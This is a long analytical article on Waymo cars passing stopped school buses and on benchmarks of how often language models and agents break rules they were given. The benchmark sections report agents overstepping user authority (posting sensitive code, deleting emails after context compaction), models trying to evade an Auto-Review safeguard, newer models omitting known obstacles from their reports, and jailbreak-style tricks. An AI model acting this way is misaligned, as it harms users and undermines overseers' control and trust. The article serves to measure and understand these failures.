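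### Before, during and after the rollout

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November, so a violation during that period may have involved a car still running the old software.

| Period | Software | Recorded violations |
|---|---|---|
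| Before 5 November 2025 | No car had the fix | 14 in Austin since the start of the school year; up to five in Atlanta since May |
| 5 to 17 November | Some cars had the fix | Up to five in Austin; at least one in Atlanta, on 11 November |
| After 17 November | All cars had the fix | Austin's total reached 24 by mid-January, including violations on 12 and 14 January; Atlanta's reached nine by late January |

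Waymo began rolling out the fix on 5 November and wrote to the Austin district that day that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The district replied on 20 November that there had been five more violations since that letter, and that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Waymo's letter had given the district good reason to think that the work was done, but because the rollout had only just begun, the violations were weaker evidence that the fix had failed than they seemed.

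A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year as of 1 December, after the rollout had ended. A citation can arrive some time after the violation, so the car may not have had the new software. The cars that committed the January violations did have it. The November update and the December recall were the same repair, although the district spoke of them as two attempts. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for software it had finished installing three weeks earlier.

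The violation counts are compatible with a modest improvement after the fix or with none, but they are hard to reconcile with a fix that stopped nearly all violations. In its November letter, the district said that Waymo was averaging 1.5 violations a week, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. From then until mid-January, the total rose from 19 to 24. Excluding the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays, that is five violations in roughly five school weeks, when the old rate would have produced seven or eight. Even with no improvement, there would be about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer violations (assuming that they occur independently, so that the count follows a Poisson distribution). One report puts the January total at 23, which makes little difference.

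In early December, Hafezizadeh let Waymo run a test in the district's parking lot. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers and followed Waymo's instructions for four hours. He told Ekbatani that there were "another two or three violations" after the test.

A test like this can show whether the cars recognise different makes of bus. It is much less useful for finding a fault that depends on traffic. The August fault occurred only when the car made a particular mistaken prediction about what another vehicle was about to do, and that is unlikely to come up often in a parking lot. Four hours is also far too short to detect a failure that happens once in a thousand encounters.

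The district had also asked for a safeguard that did not depend on the software, which was for Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. In a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to stop operating at those hours, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, but the company refused to suspend service.

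### The remote worker who answered "No"

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, as the law requires, and then drove on because a person gave it the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the sequence of events. The bus was picking up students on the other side of an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. Waymo's car was the first vehicle to stop, in daylight and clear weather.

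Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. Waymo's car sent the company's remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car passed. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody crashed.

The November fix could not have prevented this violation, because it changed how the software ranked two goals, and here the car acted on a worker's false statement that the prohibition did not apply. NTSB's preliminary account, published in March 2026, does not explain the worker's mistake. The worker may have had a poor view of the bus or assumed from the passing traffic that the bus was not loading.

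The exchange was designed so that one mistaken answer from the worker could set the car moving. The car had already stopped, and waiting for the bus to leave would have delayed it only a little. If the car also had to confirm with its own sensors that the lights were off and the arms folded, it would pass a loading bus only if the worker and the software were both wrong. But a car that mistook a parked bus for a loading one might then sit in the road for a long time, and the worker would have no quick way to release it.

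Koopman argued after the Cruise crash that the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before it moved again, but the Waymo car in Austin had that approval. Remote approval helps most when the worker sees more than the car does or checks more carefully, and someone answering brief questions from a screen in another state may not do either.

Before the incident with the remote worker, NHTSA had asked Waymo what role remote assistance played around stopped school buses, in a letter of 3 December titled *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It also asked what criteria the software or a remote worker used to decide that a car could proceed despite a stopped bus. On 14 January, two days after the incident, another Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. NTSB is investigating both incidents.

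### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after November 2025, when Waymo said all affected cars had the new software. The agency will also assess what caused these later incidents.

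A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean that NHTSA has found the remedy inadequate. The filing lists eight citations from the Austin district but marks the total count, the most useful number, as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

The fix may have had an effect even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before every car had the fix, and the period since then is much longer. Waymo could have cut the weekly rate by more than half and still have had most of its violations afterwards.

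NHTSA's statement suggests more late violations than the school districts had announced by January. The two districts had counted up to 25 violations by a few days after the rollout ended, and only about eight more by the end of January. If the agency's count includes most of those early cases, it must also include a good number of later ones missing from the districts' totals. These may have happened after January or in other cities, or may come from Waymo's own records.

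Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny could not check the claim. If it is true, it is better evidence of progress than anything from the previous winter. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. The difference between 30 and zero is far too large to be luck, provided that the district's cameras and ticketing worked as before and Waymo's cars kept encountering its buses.

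Citations are an imperfect measure of violations, because someone has to record the car and issue the ticket. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but a district without them could miss most violations. Even by Waymo's account, citations continued until about four months after the fix was supposedly complete. Most likely, the November software removed one cause and Waymo dealt with others later.

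### Are Waymo's cars better than human drivers?

Waymo has defended its cars throughout by comparing them with people. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) reports that Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in December 2025 that the November updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". The incident of 12 January gives this some support, since five other vehicles passed the same bus and only Waymo's car is known to have stopped before passing, but a single incident is weak evidence about the average driver.

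Testing the claim requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met, a number NHTSA requested from Waymo in its December letter. Peña has said the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If that means between 2,000 and 9,000 a week, the cars would have had between 22,000 and 99,000 encounters in the 11 weeks from mid-September to the start of December. About 25 recorded violations would then give a rate between one in 900 and one in 4,000 encounters. The true rate was probably higher, because the 25 violations come from only two school districts and many of the encounters may have been with buses that did not have their stop arms out.

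The human rate is just as uncertain, but Austin's records allow a rough comparison. The district now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 195 a week over a 36-week school year. Waymo's cars made 1.5 a week, about 0.8 percent of the total. They therefore did better than the average driver that autumn only if they made up more than 0.8 percent of the vehicles that met stopped buses. That share seems high for a company with about 3,000 cars spread over several cities, although robotaxis spend much more of the day on the road than private cars do.

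The company's record on crashes is much stronger. Besides the tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes that Peña described to the Senate, Waymo claims 92 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers have in the same cities. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports this figure and adds that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer. The cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025.

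Comparisons of this kind usually set the cars' crashes per mile against a human rate. They are easy to get wrong because people leave many minor crashes unreported, and because the human rate has to come from similar streets and times of day, since a mile on an empty freeway is much safer than a mile downtown. Still, such errors would have to be very large to account for a 90 percent difference, and the cars probably injure fewer people per mile.

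A fleet can have a good crash record even if its cars always violate a prohibition. Suppose (the figures are invented) that Waymo's cars met about 100,000 stopped school buses a year and passed every one, and that one pass in 100,000 injured a child. The violation rate would be 100 percent, but the violations would add only one injury a year. The fleet drives two million miles a week, or about 100 million a year, so one more injury would hardly change its injury rate per mile.

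The stop-arm law exists because children may step out from in front of a bus, where neither an approaching driver nor a car's lidar and cameras can see them. This weakens an argument Waymo could make, that a car that passes a bus without hurting anyone has done no harm. Part of this argument appears in the recall report, which states that the sensors and software for avoiding collisions kept working while the cars drove past the buses.

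Good sensors can make a collision less severe when a child runs into the road, but they cannot always prevent it. On 23 January 2026, in Santa Monica, California, a girl on her way to school ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6. It also says, based on its peer-reviewed model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the car reacted better than a person would have but still hit her, whereas a car that stays behind a stopped school bus does not depend on reacting in time.

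Averages can also mislead because human drivers pass school buses independently of each other, while Waymo's cars share their software. Many human drivers also learn from being fined. Austin recorded between 10,000 and 12,000 violations a year before it installed its present cameras in 2024, and Hafezizadeh attributes the fall since then to fewer repeat offenders. Waymo's August release put the same fault into all 3,067 of its cars. Sharing software also made the repair fast, since the November update reached the whole fleet in twelve days. But a safety record from older software may not apply to the next release. Waymo's cars drove their first 100 million miles before the August release existed, so those miles could not have revealed the fault it introduced.

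## How often do language models break rules they are given?

Rule-breaking is easier to measure in language models than in Waymo's cars. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many stopped school buses its cars have met, so their violation rate is largely guesswork. With a language model, a researcher can set a rule, create hundreds of occasions to break it and count the violations. Published rates for language models range from zero on some tests to more than half on others. The tests use different models, count different things as violations and put very different amounts of pressure on the model.

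### RULES, a test from 2023

*Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced RULES, a benchmark of 14 short role-play scenarios inspired by computer security and children's games. Each scenario gives the model instructions in plain English with up to three rules. Of the 19 rules, ten require the model to do something and nine are prohibitions. In "Encryption", for example, the model receives a secret key and must not repeat it to the user. The user then sends up to three messages, and the model fails if any of its replies breaks the rule.

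A program of a few lines checks each reply. For a prohibition like the one in Encryption, it searches the reply for the exact secret. The test is cheap and repeatable because no person or second model has to judge, but the program can miss a leak. If the password is "Open Sesame", it passes a reply that contains "open sesame".

The benchmark has 1,695 test cases in three sets. In the first set, the user talks about unrelated things. In the second, the user directly asks for something the rules forbid, such as printing the key. In the third, the user tries a trick. For example, the user might argue that the rule only forbids "printing" the key and that the model is not a printer, or start a story whose hero reads the key from an old almanac.

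Mu and colleagues tested the leading commercial models and 123 open ones, meaning models that anyone can download and run. They published pass rates, which give these violation rates for the nine prohibitions:

| Model | User asks outright | User tries a trick |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 1.3% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 17.8% | 50.4% |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 40.4% | 42.0% |
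| Claude 2.1 | 47.6% | 32.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 65.8% | 43.7% |

GPT-4 did far better than the other models, but even its strongest version failed 93 cases, including 18 in which the user simply asked it to break a rule. Claude 3 Sonnet broke a prohibition in about 9 percent of the cases where the user had not asked for anything prohibited.

Llama 2 7B Chat looks fairly good at refusing direct requests, but it failed 98 percent of the matching cases in which a rule required it to do something. A model can keep most prohibitions by doing very little, so a low violation rate is meaningful only if the model still does its job. Meta's safety training did not help in the trick cases. Before that training, the model broke prohibitions in about 21 percent of them, less than half the rate of the chat version.

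Moving the rules into the system prompt, where they should outrank the user's requests, made little difference. On the benchmark's overall scale of 0 to 10, GPT models gained at most 0.5 points, while Claude and Llama 2 Chat models lost up to 0.3.

Mu and colleagues also ran the untrained version of Llama 2 7B on every case 32 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. It passed 224 cases every time and failed 266 every time. In the other 1,205 cases, it sometimes kept the rule and sometimes broke it, so in most cases the model's obedience can only be described as a rate.

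### When the user contradicts the system prompt

The models tested in RULES are several generations old. OpenAI has since tested newer models on much the same conflict, in which the system prompt sets a rule and the user asks for something that contradicts it. A model breaks the rule if it follows the user. Every case contains this conflict because the tests are designed to provoke violations.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, point out that such failures are hard to interpret. A model that breaks a system-prompt rule may have ranked the user's request too high, or it may have been bad at following that sort of instruction, whoever gave it. They built IH-Challenge (IH stands for "instruction hierarchy"), a set of training exercises to teach models which instructions take priority.

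OpenAI published scores for its small model GPT-5-Mini before and after this training. On conflicts between the system prompt and the user, the model's score rose from 0.84 out of 1 to 0.95, so its failures fell from roughly one in six to one in twenty. On the handwritten part of RealGuardrails, a test that uses realistic system prompts, its score rose from 0.82 to 0.89. Its score for answering harmless requests rose on one test and barely moved on another, so the gains did not come from refusing everything. But its replies did somewhat worse than before in preference comparisons with other models' replies.

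Training also helped much weaker models. Mu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on only 475 examples of refusing to break a rule. Its violation rate fell from 57 percent to zero when the user asked it outright to break a rule, and from 54 to 4 percent when the user tried a trick. The examples closely resembled the test, so the gain would probably be smaller for a new kind of rule.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its flagship model, gives one of the lowest published rates. In a test where an automated attacker played a user trying to override the rules in the system prompt, the model followed the rules 99.99 percent of the time, or about one violation in 10,000 attempts. However, OpenAI had also used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train the model against such attempts, so an attacker that used different methods might succeed more often.

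### The same request in different words

A model that follows a requirement once may miss it when the user rewords the request slightly. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured how often this happens in 46 models. They started from IFEval, a widely used set of 541 requests with requirements a program can check, such as a 400-word minimum for a blog post about sleep.

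A language model wrote nine variants of each request. Three reword the request without changing its meaning. Three add a compatible requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs, but the program still checks only the original one. The last three change a detail, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", and the program checks the new version. A second model screened out variants that were faulty or impossible to satisfy.

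Dong and colleagues give a model credit for a request only if it passes the original and all nine variants, a measure they call reliable@10. GPT-5 had the best result of the 46 models. It passed 95.9 percent of the original requests, but all ten versions of only 78.4 percent. Rewording alone lowered its score less, and it passed the original and all three rewordings for 90.4 percent of requests.

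If GPT-5 had failed each version independently 4.1 percent of the time, it would have passed all ten only about 66 percent of the time (0.959¹⁰). It passed all ten more often than that, so its failures are probably concentrated in certain requests, while it handles others correctly however the user words them.

Nobody in this study was trying to make the models fail. A violation could also be trivial, such as a blog post two words too short, and the models were mostly told to do things rather than to avoid them. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about prohibitions, but they give a reason not to trust a test that tried a prohibition in a single wording. The drop also varied in size between models. Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original requests and 7th on reliable@10, so a developer who picked a model by its ordinary score could easily pick one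 of the less consistent ones.

### Agents that do more than the user asked

Agents can break rules through their actions as well as their writing. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents exceed the authority a user has given them. The researchers, mostly at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 44 real cases of agents overstepping and rebuilt each one as a task in a simulated environment. They then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure to bring the total to 286 tasks, in areas from travel to healthcare.

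Each task comes with a list of actions that the user did not authorise. A run counts as a violation if the agent performs any of them, even if no harm follows. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why some code does not compile and to consult an online forum. Although the user never allowed it to post anything, the agent posts some of the user's sensitive code in a forum reply before reporting the correct fix.

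The researchers left every unauthorised action technically possible, and they checked that an agent could finish each task without it. The agent could also put questions to a simulated user at any time. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort inside three harnesses, a harness being the software that supplies a model with tools and feeds the results back to it. That gave 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of the runs:

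| Model | Average violation rate | Range across harnesses and effort levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 10.5–19.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 15.7–21.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 16.8–21.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 19.2–26.6% |

The ranges overlap a good deal. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped least often on average, but in its worst combination it did so slightly more often than GLM 5.3 did in its best. Someone choosing an agent would have to look at the whole product, not only the model inside it.

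More reasoning did not help overall, with violation rates of 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort. With more effort, GPT-5.6 Sol improved a little and Claude Sonnet 5 got a little worse. Completing the task did not indicate that an agent had followed the rules, since 19.1 percent of completed runs contained a violation. Agents that consulted the user before finishing had a violation rate of 14.0 percent, compared with 21.6 percent for those that did not. But when an agent both consulted the user and broke a rule, it usually did not ask until after the violation.

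In 118 of the tasks, the researchers planted malicious text, such as a forged approval, to mislead the agent. The other 168 contained only ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or an approved procedure with more steps than an unapproved shortcut. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents broke rules 23.5 percent of the time under ordinary pressures, with no attacker involved, and 17.6 percent of the time when the task contained malicious text.

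The researchers did not show the agent any text that named the unauthorised action or warned against it, so the 19.2 percent is not the rate at which agents break an explicit "never". The agent had to infer the limit from the request, much as an assistant asked to suggest which emails to delete should understand that this isn't permission to delete them. An explicit prohibition would probably have lowered the rate, but the study did not measure by how much.

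*BABA-Bench* (2026) provides some evidence of how often agents break explicit rules. Its agents manage a patient's affairs over long tasks, such as scheduling care and releasing medical records. They have a written playbook that specifies when they need consent, and they opened it in 76 percent of runs. Agents that had read the playbook still acted without a required permission in 29 percent of runs, averaged over nine models, compared with 39 percent for agents that had not read it. The examples are slips during ordinary work, such as booking an appointment before the patient had agreed, rather than responses to someone demanding a violation.

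Agents that read the rule broke it less often, but a rate of 29 percent is still very high for a rule about consent. The rate is partly due to the difficulty of the scenarios. In seven of them, agents achieved every required result in 52 runs, but none of those runs passed the strict scoring. Each of the seven contained a permission that almost every agent missed.

### Do newer models do better?

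The fairest way to judge progress is to compare older and newer models on the same test. RULES and the ten-version test allow this, as do two of OpenAI's own tests. One measures how often models try to get around Auto-Review, a safeguard in the company's coding agent, Codex. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's account of the system card, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried 5 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The other, ExploitGym HoneyPot, tempts a model to go outside its assigned task, imitating the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, citing The Verge, gives results for two of the company's cybersecurity models.

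| Test | What counts as a violation | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULES | Breaking a prohibition when the user asks outright | GPT-3.5, March 2023: 32% | GPT-3.5, January 2024: 13% |
| Ten versions of a request | Failing at least one version | GPT-3.5, November 2023: 72% | GPT-5: 22% |
| Auto-Review | Trying to get around the safeguard | GPT-5.6 Sol: 5% | GPT-6 Astra: none |
| ExploitGym HoneyPot | Going outside the task | GPT-5.6 Cyber: about 5% | GPT-6 Cyber: under 1% |

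Models have become much better at following prohibitions, but progress has not been steady. On the direct requests in RULES, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 broke prohibitions 7 percent of the time, and the January 2024 version in the table broke them more often. Claude 3 Sonnet also did worse than its predecessor, Claude 2.1. Among open models, scores for prohibitions had either no correlation or a negative one with scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so more capable models were not necessarily more obedient, at least in that generation.

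Recent releases also show mixed results. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card for the successors to GPT-6 Astra. These models performed about as well as Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles from their reports and less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model past its safety training). OpenAI responded by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests.

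Anthropic likewise describes Claude Sonnet 5 as better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, including risky behaviour that the model starts on its own. It was slightly worse at resisting harmful system prompts, and it fell short of the company's larger models. The summary gives the direction of each change but no violation rates. Zhang and colleagues, working outside the company, reported a rate of 17.9 percent for Sonnet 5, but they tested only one generation of models, so their study cannot show a trend.

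### Why the rates cannot be averaged

Averaging these results would not produce a meaningful rate, because they measure different kinds of behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tried to get around Auto-Review 5 percent of the time and exceeded the user's authority in 15.4 percent of the runs by Zhang and colleagues. Both figures may well be accurate, since the first counts attempts to evade a particular safeguard and the second counts any of a list of unauthorised actions in many kinds of work.

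The studies also define a case differently. In RULES, a case is a conversation with at most three tested replies. Dong and colleagues count a group of ten requests as one case, and an agent's run can contain dozens of actions, any of which could break a rule. Violations also vary in seriousness, from leaving out a sentence to giving a patient's records to the wrong person. An average across the studies would mostly reflect which tests researchers chose to build and how many cases they put in each.

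In these results, stronger provocation did not consistently lead to more rule-breaking. GPT-6 Astra broke its rules in about one in 10,000 attempts by an attacker trying only to make it do so. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' study overstepped far more often when given only a vague instruction. The models differ, so this is not a clean comparison, but resisting a hostile user and noticing the limits of an ordinary task seem to be fairly separate skills.

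### Tests and ordinary use

Developers often object, fairly, that tests select hard cases. OpenAI says in the Astra system card that it built its main safety benchmarks around conversations its existing models had handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent average use. Zhang and colleagues also derived all their tasks from cases in which an agent had already overstepped. They nevertheless write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. That does not follow, because most everyday tasks are probably not much like those in the benchmark.

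How much the benchmark's 19.2 percent overstepping rate matters depends on how common such hard situations are in everyday work. Suppose (the figure is invented) that one everyday task in 50 resembles those in the benchmark and that agents never overstep in the rest. An agent would then overstep in about one task in 260, compared with about one in five on the benchmark. A busy office would still see that quite often.

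Other features of the tests push the measured rate down. Zhang and colleagues counted only the unauthorised actions on their list, so an agent could overstep in some other way and still pass. They also stopped each run after about five minutes or 35 steps, whereas people leave agents working for hours. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in real work. The Insider reports that this possibility still worries OpenAI. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. The rate in ordinary use is probably still lower than the benchmark figures suggest, but no one knows by how much.

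OpenAI has come closest to measuring ordinary use. It simulated more than 54,000 tasks drawn from its own staff's work with Codex, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks were apparently not picked for difficulty, which makes this better evidence of progress in everyday work than most benchmarks. But OpenAI did not state the rate for either model, so the result doesn't show how often they misbehave. A flag also covers serious misbehaviour of any kind, so it need not mean that the model broke a rule it had been given.

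User complaints give a rough idea of what goes wrong outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts roughly 6,600 reports of agent failures, including posts on Reddit. In 7.5 percent of the reports, the agent had gone beyond the scope of the task, and in 4.2 percent it had taken a consequential step without asking. Another 1.3 percent described agents that had bypassed or switched off a security control. Reports of agents failing to ask when they should were more than three times as common as reports of agents asking needlessly, although people may just be more likely to complain about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question.

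These percentages are shares of complaints, not tasks, so they are not violation rates. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) has the same limitation. It classifies documented incidents, including cases where agents broke rules that people had set in advance, but nobody knows how many runs passed without incident. Only the companies that run the systems can count those.

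## Why do language models break rules they can repeat?

A model can often quote a rule correctly right after breaking it, because quoting a rule and obeying it are different tasks. A stated rule works only by changing how likely each possible next piece of text is. For example, "never email anyone outside the company" makes an outside address less likely to appear in the next command. The model can quote this rule by copying one line, but obeying it requires that line to influence every relevant command, including one the model writes an hour later. Nothing in the model checks the finished command against the rule.

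A stated rule can strongly influence what a model does. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models nine office tasks that each ended with a request for something a rule prohibited, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The models did the prohibited thing 47 percent of the time without the rule, but never with the rule in view. A larger run with five of the models also produced no violations in 270 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.4 percent. These conditions were easy because the session was short, the rule was clear and the request plainly fell under it.

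### Rules that drop out of the context window

A long coding job can produce several hundred thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), more than many models' context windows can hold. When the window is nearly full, the software running the agent usually asks the model to summarise its work, then replaces the old text with the summary. Engineers call this compaction. A rule in the old text stays in the context window only if the summary restates it.

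Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, measured the effect with an agent that tidied an inbox. The user asked it to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". Once the session exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the user sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails without permission afterwards in 30 of them.

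The summary omitted the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule. When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, which is still a lot for a rule the user has just repeated. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. The restated rule may therefore have conflicted with a summary that called for deletion.

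The agent in this experiment ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model much weaker than the leading commercial ones. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied stronger models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. Each new summary drew on the previous one, so a lost rule could rarely be recovered. Averaged over all its summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7 of the three rules, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5. Each model had explicit instructions from the harness to keep any constraints that should persist.

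Prohibitions seem especially easy to lose. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed omitted 6.2 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that models mainly include what they need to continue the task. A model can infer much of what the user wanted built from its files, but an instruction not to touch a certain folder may exist only in the conversation.

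The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. Chen had three models write summaries and gave each summary to all three. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7 percent of the time when it worked from its own summaries, but 53 percent with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93 to 13 percent when it received GLM's summaries. A company that tests only the model doing the work could easily miss violations caused by the summaries.

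This is probably the easiest cause in this section to fix. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system prompt that the harness preserved. Copying the rule back in after each compaction also reduced violations to zero. Wang and colleagues used a small model to pick out the user's constraints and keep them in a separate list, which preserved more than 90 percent of them. Both methods need someone or something to recognise which sentences are rules, and Chen notes that his method cannot protect a rule that nobody has stated.

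### Rules that weaken while still in view

A rule can also lose influence while its text is still in the context window. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 12 models through a scripted debugging session. Early on, each model read a policy file and acknowledged its eight formatting rules. Three of the rules required something, such as including an incident number in every reply, and the other five prohibited something, such as using bullet points.

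With 20 long tool descriptions added to the context window, Mistral Large 3 followed the bullet-point rule 73 percent of the time at turn 5 and 33 percent at turn 16. It included the incident number every time, so someone who checked only for the number would have concluded that the model was still following the policy. The decline isn't inevitable, since Gemma 4 31B hardly broke any rules at any length.

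Gamage's explanation for the decline is that attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text, is spread over more and more material, but the experiment does not establish this. Another possibility is that required text reinforces itself. Every reply with the incident number is an example for the next one, whereas a reply without bullet points is a much less noticeable example. The final request was also for a detailed report, which models often write with bullet points. The study tested only formatting rules, so it is unclear whether a rule against revealing passwords would weaken at the same rate.

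### Competing instructions

The training that teaches models to rank the system prompt above the user also teaches them to rank the user above text returned by tools. In one training example from *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), the system prompt tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. The correct reply treats the user's message as text and puts it inside the tags. The model sees this reply and an incorrect one, and training makes the correct one more likely. Adding such conflicts to existing training data improved how well the model followed the ranking, without much effect on its other abilities.

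The ranking of instructions is therefore also a trained tendency and can fail like any other. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on more than 2,300 conflicts. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6 percent of its conflicts with the user, and followed the user in 69.6 percent of conflicts with text from a tool. The best configuration scored 97.8 percent overall and the worst 32.9 percent. When the user contradicted the system prompt, the models were worst at following restrictions on which tools they could call. This is worrying for agents, because those restrictions control what they do as well as what they write.

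A system prompt comes before the user's message, arrives through a separate channel, and often reads like official policy. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separated these factors by sending the same conflicting instructions in different arrangements to 14 open models. In one trial, five sources each specified a different style of capitalization and separators for field names. Qwen3-8B used the style that a configuration tool had returned instead of the one in the operator's policy.

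The order of the instructions strongly affected which one models followed. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models that followed one of them chose the first 72 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. When the lines were in separate messages, this share fell to between 23 and 63 percent. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the operator's line when they acted at all, but every Qwen model followed it less than half the time when a conflicting line came later.

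The system prompt's special status did not reliably help either. In tasks that involved tools or files, all 14 models followed a policy 6 to 49 percentage points less often when it came first in the system prompt than when the same text came first in a user message with a label naming its source. A policy's wording may matter more than whether it is in the system prompt. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) describes earlier tests in which models often ignored the system prompt's priority but readily complied with text that claimed authority or expertise.

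The percentages come from open models making mostly harmless choices, so they may not apply to a leading commercial model with a safety rule. But they show that a rule with the same wording can hold in one arrangement and fail in another. A developer who moves a rule from a user message to the system prompt should test it again.

### Rules the model fails to apply

Sometimes the rule is in the model's context window and nothing competes with it, but the model does not recognize that it applies to the case. *Beyond Instruction Following* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes triggering errors, in which the model picks the wrong rule for the case, from execution errors, in which it picks the right rule but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

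Suppose an agent may not share customer data with outsiders. If it sends the data to a contractor with a company email address because it did not recognise the contractor as an outsider, it has made a triggering error. If it recognises the contractor as an outsider but sends the data with only the customers' names deleted, leaving in their account numbers, it has made an execution error.

Sun and colleagues gave models a question, the rule that applied and two rules that did not, and had them choose a rule before using it. They made the rules' conclusions false so that models could not get the expected answer from their own knowledge. The models tended to make triggering errors when a rule had a complicated condition, such as a long chain of family relationships, and execution errors when the condition was simple but the conclusion was strange. Extra rules made the choice harder. In a version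 with true rules, GPT-4o answered 81 percent of the family questions correctly with only the rule it needed, and 65 percent with two irrelevant rules added. Newer models would probably do better, but companies also give them much longer lists of rules.

A triggering error resembles misperception in a self-driving car, such as the Uber car's failure to classify the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian. But the car recorded each label it gave her, which let investigators find the error. A language model keeps no separate list of what it has recognised. It recognises the case and applies the rule in the same computation, so a wrong answer may not show which part failed. Sun and colleagues had to make the models name a rule first so they could tell the two errors apart.

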